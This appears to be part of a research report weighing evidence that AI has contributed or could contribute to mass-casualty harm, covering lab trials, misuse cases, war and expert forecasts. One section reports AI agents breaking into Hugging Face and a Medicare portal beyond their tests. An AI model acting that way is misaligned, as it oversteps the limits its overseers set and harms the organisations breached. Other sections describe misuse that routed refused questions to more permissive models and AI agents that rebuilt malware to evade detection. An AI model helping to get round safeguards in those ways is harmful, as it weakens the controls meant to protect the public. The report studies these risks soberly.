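The type of task explains the largest disagreement between the trials. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both studied novices who used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why one team found a large benefit and the other a small, uncertain one. Someone at a computer can score a point by copying a correct answer, but someone in a laboratory has to notice what went wrong, describe it, get good advice and carry it out without contaminating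 the cells, and a mistake at any of these stages can set the work back by days.

Safeguards can't explain that gap either, since the laboratory volunteers had the less restricted models and gained less. But safeguards do matter for ordinary users. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of people with AI showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, but that was in 2025, and many of their questions may have seemed harmless. Anthropic has since added biology safeguards to its general-use model, so ordinary users may have more trouble today.

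The age of the models matters most when people apply these results to the present. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial, which took a team of four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests of models alone are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but METR says that finding skilled people to run more trials is a bigger obstacle than the money.

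## What has happened so far in the real world

Trials measure how much AI helps by comparing volunteers who do harmless tasks with and without it. Real cases show what people do with AI, but they have no such comparison group, so it is much harder to tell whether AI made a difference. If someone asks a chatbot about explosives and then sets off a bomb, they may have learned something essential from it, or something they could easily have found with a web search.

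Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said on 13 October 2026 that AI's potential to change the threat from biological weapons was "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. In the best-documented cases of individuals who killed after using chatbots, each killed far fewer than 50 people, the lowest threshold for a mass-casualty event. The strongest case that AI has already contributed to deaths on a large scale comes from war, where armies have used it to choose targets.

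### Scientists who used Claude on viruses and toxins

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which working scientists had used the company's Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic named no countries or institutions and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
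| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | Edited later research papers | Blocked the first requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan experiments and analyse data, over thousands of messages | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
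| An atlas of venom molecules, with software to improve them | Helped build both | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Mostly let it through |

AI was clearly used in all five cases, but it probably didn't make much difference. Anthropic judged Claude's help with the bird flu research to be limited and mainly clerical. Claude contributed more to the grant application, supplying the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. But a laboratory that can handle live orthopoxviruses could have written the application without Claude. If Claude saved the scientists three weeks of writing, it would have shortened a three-year project by about 2%.

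Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, told the journal Science that many, perhaps all, of these experiments were basic research. According to the Greek news site Dnews, he reasoned that virologists often put mutations already found in nature into a suitable virus, or a stand-in for one, to see what changes. Such work can help people understand how a virus causes disease and how to treat it, and doesn't mean that somebody is designing a worse virus.

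The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky experiments with viruses, objected that all five groups had tried to hide who they were and get round Claude's restrictions, and said that conscientious researchers doing basic research don't behave like that. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the regions concerned, and a scientist there who wanted help with a harmless experiment would also have to hide.

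Some of the behaviour is harder to explain innocently. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a platform whose developers had built and tested a way to send biology questions to a more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. The scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep descriptions of them vague in the progress reports. Both actions may still be innocent, because many biologists find the filters too strict and laboratories keep unpublished work from their rivals.

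Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the published accounts whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. Wain-Hobson said he would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding, their institutions' ties and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Anthropic withheld the names to protect the scientists, so nobody outside the company, including Koblentz, can check.

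Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, saw nothing in the report that people couldn't have done without AI, though he thought AI made the methods accessible to more people. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was more worried. He fears AI that speeds up advanced biology in a country that imports the ingredients of its drugs and vaccines and whose people are losing trust in its health agencies. But he too said none of this was evidence of an imminent attack.

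Anthropic similarly considers the cases evidence that institutions linked to hostile states are doing research with both peaceful and military uses, and want American models for it. When it searched 30 days of activity connected with such institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are therefore better evidence of who wants AI's help than of how much it helps them.

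Research can also spread without anyone misusing a chatbot. Digi24 reports that in 2025 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained an AI system to predict the effects of powerful sea snail nerve toxins on human cells, which could help in developing antidotes. American officials became concerned when Chinese researchers used the results to build a tool for designing new toxins. The Chinese researchers said they only wanted to make medicines.

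Two days before Anthropic's report, Google disclosed that somebody had tried to get a complete guide to making biological weapons from its Gemini model, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. Anthropic argues that people who reveal their intentions so openly are usually not very sophisticated. That is reassuring about the person who asked Gemini, but it also implies that the most capable attackers would be the hardest to notice.

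### The alleged ricin plot in India

The closest thing to a biological attack linked to AI is an alleged plot in India. On one day in November 2025, police in the state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men. Prosecutors say the three were linked to Islamic State and planned to poison people in public places with ricin, a toxin from castor seeds. The National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism police, took over the case in January 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*, the agency says the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory and that a foreign handler had promised to make him Islamic State's leader in South Asia.

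IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested the charges. The agency's summary also left unclear whether the preparations had reached an operational stage.

Digi24 reports that the doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about producing ricin, but that it isn't clear whether the answers helped. There is reason to doubt that they helped much, since ricin has been known for more than a century and the main suspect had a medical degree. According to the agency, he also had money, accomplices and instructions from abroad.

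The plot matters more as evidence about intent. Righetti's estimate, described earlier, implies that fewer than three people a year worldwide seriously try to start an epidemic without AI. The accused men wouldn't count towards that number because ricin isn't contagious. But if the charges are true, they wanted to kill many strangers with a biological toxin, and at least one of them sought help from AI.

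### What MI5 has seen

McCallum knows about plots that never reach the newspapers, so his October speech is more useful than most warnings. LBC quotes him as saying that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. He also mentioned drones that use AI. He treated biological weapons as the most serious possible misuse, but as a future one.

Answering questions afterwards, he said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for the past 25 years but had not found them easy to get. He fears first that AI will give people of low ability dangerous knowledge if its safeguards fail, and second that it could produce entirely new pathogens. According to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026 to "separate the bluster from the realities".

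An intelligence chief has some interest in describing new threats, which help justify his budget, so his "not yet" is more believable. But he gave no details of the plots MI5 had uncovered, so outsiders can't judge whether AI would have made them deadlier.

### Killers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025, a US special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel, shooting himself moments before the explosion. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police released messages showing that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms. OpenAI said the answers contained warnings and information that was already public. He had years of military training, so it is very unlikely that he needed the chatbot to carry out the attack.

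In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who planted it and injured four others. According to the FBI's court filing against a suspected accomplice, the bomber had used an AI chat program to look up explosives, and the suspect had shipped him a large quantity of a chemical for making them.

In the deadliest of these attacks, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided there was no sign of an imminent attack. People can learn to fire a gun without a chatbot, so the case matters mainly because OpenAI had a warning sign eight months in advance.

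Other cases involve a single victim. Police in Pune, India, say a woman and her co-accused used ChatGPT, a fake Instagram account and films about murder in the alleged killing of her fiancé, according to IANS's *Fake social media account, ChatGPT used in Ketan Agarwal's murder* (2026). A man in California is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. According to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026), he says he became suspicious after finding a note that listed substances and doses, some marked "lethal". These are accusations from a charge sheet and a lawsuit, and each gives only one side.

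Cases like these will become more common even if chatbots never help anyone kill. At a low estimate, nearly 9% of people worldwide use leading AI systems every week. If killers used AI as often as everyone else, police who searched the devices of 100 killers would find that about nine had used it in the past week, and more in countries where chatbots are especially popular. Finding that a killer used ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the killing. If the killer asked it about the method he later used, that is stronger evidence, but investigators would still need to know whether he could easily have found the answer elsewhere.

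This doesn't rule out a more dangerous effect, since a chatbot could encourage someone who was hesitating or help him plan more carefully without changing his choice of weapon. But an attacker with a gun or a home-made bomb is limited by how many people are nearby, however good his advice, so these cases offer little support for the claim that AI will soon let individuals kill on a much larger scale.

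### Hackers with AI agents

AI has clearly made a difference in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. Claude's output also contained errors, such as passwords that didn't work.

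Anthropic reports that by September 2026, every class of attacker it had investigated, from state spies to lone individuals, was working this way. It describes a Russian-speaking espionage group with more than 20 targets. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. Criminals believed to belong to the ShinyHunters group used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into one software company and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

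Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill no longer separates the more dangerous attackers from the rest, and that how well they organise AI agents now matters more.

But the victims lost data, money and secrets. At an airline, the criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of passengers' records. Their claim with the most obvious physical consequences concerned an energy company, where they said they could remotely control the current that customers' home chargers supplied to electric cars. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim. Even if it is true, disrupting car chargers would do far less harm than leaving a city without power for weeks.

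McCallum also mentioned a destructive cyberattack on an energy generator in Britain, LBC reports, and attacks on energy and water systems elsewhere, including in the United States. He cited them as a reason for the public to prepare for disruption, and in that part of the speech he didn't say that the attackers had used AI. People attack essential services and AI makes hackers faster, but these cases don't show that an AI-assisted attack on such services has killed anyone.

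### When developers' own agents broke in

Some of the intrusions in 2026 involved no outside attacker. AI developers' own agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, and into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Claude models also breached several organisations during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by pausing some of their work.

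These are the best real-world examples so far of AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them. They weaken the argument that such behaviour exists only in thought experiments or artificial tests, because the agents broke into the systems of real organisations that hadn't agreed to take part. They also show that a company can cause a security breach without meaning to, so the number of people who want to cause harm matters less for hacking than for biology.

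The developers could still pause their tests and change their safeguards, so they had not fully lost control. But breaking into other people's computers is one of the abilities an agent would need to resist being shut down, which is a good reason to take the incidents seriously.

These incidents harmed computer security and are much weaker evidence about lethal harm. An agent that enters a website gains access to data, but it would have to do much more to kill anyone. It might kill by accident if it changed medical records or shut down equipment that patients relied on. An agent that ignores the limits of a test might also ignore limits in more sensitive places, but that is a prediction about future agents.

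### AI and deaths in war

Armies already have the motive to kill and, in most cases, the weapons, so AI could increase casualties just by helping them find more targets or hit them more often.

There is good evidence that the Israeli army has used AI to find targets in Gaza. In 2023 its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said the army used to find about 50 targets there a year. During the fighting in 2021, he said, a machine found 100 a day, and the army attacked about half of them.

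In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war that began in October 2023. The officers said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that an officer might spend only 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. If these figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts verified each target independently.

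If the officers are telling the truth, AI has probably contributed to far more deaths in Gaza than in all the attacks by chatbot users combined. It is very hard to say how many, because many people on the list were never killed and the dead include many others. The officers said that commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians. People set that limit, and it may have affected the death toll more than the software did.

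Nobody knows what the army would have done without the software, either. Suppose AI raises the number of targets an army can find from 100 a month to 300, and each strike kills three people. If a lack of targets had been limiting its strikes, AI adds 600 deaths a month. If the army would have dropped the same number of bombs anyway, on less carefully chosen buildings, AI adds none and might save some lives. Kochavi's figures suggest targets were scarce before, which makes the first possibility more likely.

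In Ukraine, drones cause most of the casualties at the front, according to Ukrainian officials. Human pilots fly most of them by video, but some drones have software that keeps them on course for the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 drones would score 75 hits instead of 15. The software would account for the 60 extra hits, but nobody could tell which hits a pilot would have missed. Many of these hits are on vehicles and equipment, not people.

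Fully autonomous attacks are even harder to confirm. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a connection to an operator, but it didn't establish that a drone had killed anyone in this mode. A drone looks the same from the outside whether a person or a program chose the target, and the wreckage may not show which did.

Armed groups have begun to use commercial models too. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers while working on a guided rocket and missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. A small Russian team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that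 could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards.

Another user, whom Anthropic believes to be a Chinese military researcher, built software for planning attacks on air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Somebody connected with Iran had Claude compile handbooks on the positions of US naval forces from public information. Anthropic doesn't link either case to any deaths.

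The weapons developers already had the hardware and knew how to use it, so AI saved them programming work. This fits Lentzos's view that AI mostly strengthens organisations that are already capable. It gives much less support to Schmidt's warning in London about evil people gaining new ways to kill, because governments fighting wars had many ways to kill before AI.

### What outsiders can't see

Some cases are kept completely secret. Armies rarely publish how they choose targets, and intelligence agencies don't want to reveal what they know. Anthropic says that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak, because mosquitoes already spread the virus.

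The public also depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how common misuse is. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to trusted users, which suits a company that sells closed models, and in the same report it accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude. But the report also includes embarrassing facts that an advertisement would have left out, such as the return of the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya case within days of being banned.

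AI companies can report only the misuse they can see. Anthropic agrees not to keep some business customers' data, and the platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide what its users were asking. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that work offline. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Human rights groups have documented Malian security services abducting opposition figures and journalists, and Anthropic's data won't show whether the system helps them find others.

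Near misses can also easily go unnoticed, since a rocket can fail without anyone outside hearing about it. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but the individual reports stay confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with the authorities, but it doesn't help outsiders judge how close anyone has come to causing mass casualties.

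A mass-casualty attack would be hard to hide, but AI's role in it could go undetected. Investigators learned what the Las Vegas bomber had asked an AI because he used a commercial service that kept a record. Someone who ran an open-weight model on his own computer and then destroyed the disk would leave no such record, and people might count the attack as one that didn't involve AI.

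## What experts and forecasters expect

Tests, trials and past cases don't settle how likely an AI disaster is, and some near misses never become public. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked people to estimate the probability. Most of those asked are specialists in AI or biology, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Their answers show how informed people weigh the existing evidence, but add no new facts about AI.

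### A harmful event by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public what they expect from AI, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

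The institute also asked when the event would happen, if it happened at all. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplied by the 62% and 70% chances that the event would happen, these answers imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and about 18% and 35% for superforecasters.

These products are rough, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance, and place 60%, 25% and 10% of that chance, respectively, before 2031. Their chances for the event before 2031 are then 12%, 15.5% and 9%, with a median of 12%. Multiplying the two medians, 62% and 25%, gives 15.5% instead.

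The event also needn't kill anyone. An AI-driven cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya, which caused no confirmed deaths, would qualify because of its financial damage alone. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. So the 62% is not a forecast that somebody will use AI to commit mass murder, and much of it may be unrelated to Schmidt's biological route.

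Ordinary online fraud is unlikely to reach the financial threshold of $100 billion. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Both figures are totals for a year of separate crimes.

### A global catastrophe

The institute asked the same panel about a global catastrophe caused by AI, one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

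| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk under rapid progress is five times the risk under slow progress by 2050 and 2100, but more than 12 times by 2030. Each row assumes one pace of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, ignoring anything in between, would put the overall risk by 2030 at about 0.26%.

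One panel can consistently find a harmful event fairly likely and a global catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely. A global catastrophe means about 800 million deaths, 16 million times the 50-death threshold for a harmful event. If the probability roughly halved each time the number of deaths rose tenfold, the 16% chance of a harmful event would shrink to about 0.1% for a global catastrophe, close to the panel's figure for slow progress. By the same rule, an event with 100,000 deaths would have a 1% to 2% chance by 2031. This is only a rough guide, because the institute didn't ask about that threshold and some of the 16% belongs to events with no deaths. Some forecasters also said larger disasters were less likely because smaller ones would frighten governments into acting first.

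The panel also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share was roughly 30%. Part of the disagreement was about what to blame on AI. Some forecasters thought AI would soon be so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. The two groups might well disagree about whether to blame AI for a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI system.

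Experts disagree a lot around these medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

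In July 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

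Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But SecureBio and the institute soon found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, as the institute reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. This doesn't necessarily mean that the risk has risen fivefold.

That doesn't follow, because the participants were judging what else would probably be true if AI did so well on the test. Someone who expected this after 2030, when asked to imagine it by early 2026, would reasonably assume that AI was also improving unusually fast in other ways, including at helping people in a laboratory. Part of the jump to 1.5% may reflect that assumption. If the test was just easier for AI than people thought, a high score is weaker evidence that AI can help anyone make a virus. The Active Site trial also suggests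 this, since it found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory.

A later survey also fits poorly with a fivefold rise. After o3 passed the threshold, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths, so most of them evidently didn't think the risk had reached 1.5%. They may still have seen a smaller increase, and the comparison is imperfect because the two surveys had different participants.

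Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards in a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments banned open-weight frontier models, AI companies stopped people from getting round their models' restrictions, and the law made DNA companies screen their customers and orders. Together, those measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The 0.4% reflects what the experts think strict rules could achieve, so it is weak evidence about the rules in force today.

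Righetti co-wrote this study, so his own estimate, which rises sevenfold with AI's help, is not fully independent of it.

### Where experts and superforecasters part

The institute held a larger tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade one another. The results for pathogens, as reported by Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, differed most where history was least helpful:

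| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median biorisk expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Global catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Experts and forecasters gave similar estimates of the risk from natural catastrophes, where they could look at past plagues, but their estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction differed by a factor of a hundred.

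The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, whether a government or anyone else used it. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by governments and 0.038 by others. Yet the experts gave a higher probability than the superforecasters did to an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity. They may have been thinking of the years after 2050, of laboratory accidents or of a pathogen that an AI system releases. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their answers about particular routes. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so one or two people could have changed the median a lot.

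Long discussion doesn't necessarily lead to agreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI debate with sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might resolve the disagreement. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair, so the two sides could still disagree almost as much in 2030.

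### Why 272 experts gave higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming figures from a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). They rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against them.

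Two of the 24 categories are close to Schmidt's warning. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%. The two categories overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice.

Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage or caused intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* notes that experts were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so financial damage alone could make an outcome catastrophic. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They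 probably had damage to democracy or public trust in mind, since it is hard to believe that they expected it to kill a million people within five years.

The figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can raise considerably. If nine experts say 5% and one says 95%, the mean is 14% but the median is 5%.

No one can work out the chance of at least one catastrophe from the list either, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability and the risks are related, since one disaster could belong to several categories. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues found that tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The different thresholds explain much of the gap between those estimates and the Delphi panel's. But thresholds don't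 fully explain why the panel's estimates also differ from those of LEAP, whose experts gave about 16% by 2031 to an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower one for deaths. Intangible harms and the use of means may account for the rest, or the Delphi panel may be more pessimistic.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

The Active Site trial gave forecasters a rare chance to be wrong about biology within months. Before the results came out, they predicted what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks:

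| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group's median forecast was too high, both for novices working without AI and for those using it. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, the superforecasters were the most accurate, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. Perhaps people who handle cells every day forget how hard that is for a beginner. Parry, Williams and colleagues warn in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

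Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. On the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The change in the overall median is small compared with the spread of all the estimates before the forecasters saw the results, when the middle half ranged 200-fold, from 0.005% to 1%.

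Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, in most cases by more than five years, and overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. These mistakes suggest that they assumed too close a link between answering questions and doing laboratory work. The second mistake matters more for estimating deaths, because an attacker has to make the pathogen.

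It would be unwise to expect forecasters to repeat the second mistake. In their revised forecasts, they expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Those are small increases, and AI has repeatedly improved faster on tests than most forecasters expected. If a new trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half of the trial's participants succeeded, the median forecaster would put it at 1.3%.

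Superforecasters probably deserve a little more weight than specialists on questions like these. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* mentions a group of practised forecasters who appear to have beaten disease-modelling experts on several Covid questions. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, often about politics. Little usually changes over a few months, so someone who rarely expects dramatic change will score well on such questions and may still be badly wrong about a new technology over decades.

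### Who gets asked, and in what words

Researchers can't choose experts on catastrophe at random. The institute recruited some experts for its 2022 tournament through organisations that study existential risk, which seldom employ people who dismiss the danger. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. The 2025 study drew on a broader group, including the heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, but it also recruited people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity.

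The median participant at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk estimated a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* calls such estimates highly subjective and unreliable, partly because the survey did not adjust for who chose to respond.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answer a lot. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers how likely human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was. Different people got different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for future AI causing this outcome, but 10% for people's inability to control AI causing it. Losing control of AI is one way that AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than AI causing it in any way.

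LEAP has had trouble of this kind too. In 2025 it asked panelists what percentage of their fellow panelists would eventually say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, which isn't the same as the probability of each. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 30% chance could still expect hardly any panelists to choose it. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) also argued that even the slow scenario described AI very close to human level. If so, panelists had no way to say what they expected if AI fell short of that scenario, and the 0.08% may be too high for such a world.

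Definitions can also make it hard to decide whether a prediction came true. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares questions on two prediction sites, asked whether this would count as a disaster, and some of the questions didn't explicitly rule it out. A strict definition can also exclude an event that seems to fit. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

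### Why tiny probabilities are so hard to check

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without such an epidemic is only slight evidence for the lower forecast, because the first forecaster gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%. Ten such years would favour the lower forecast by only about 1.13 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take nearly 250. A single epidemic of that size would favour the higher forecast by five to one.

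Forecasters of cyberattacks can compare their estimates with decades of recorded break-ins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology has no similar record, because sophisticated modern attacks have been so rare that experts must reason about events that never happened. Some researchers hope that language models could replace, or at least supplement, human experts, and participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to test the idea. But the models' estimates couldn't be checked against a record of real attacks either, and the human experts they would imitate don't agree.

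Researchers can ask forecasters more questions that will be answered within a year or two, as they did with the Active Site trial. Williams suggests others, such as how many DNA companies will voluntarily screen their customers. Accurate answers would show which forecasters understand laboratories, companies and regulators. They would be much weaker evidence of who can predict how many people will try to start an epidemic, because hardly anyone has tried to start one.
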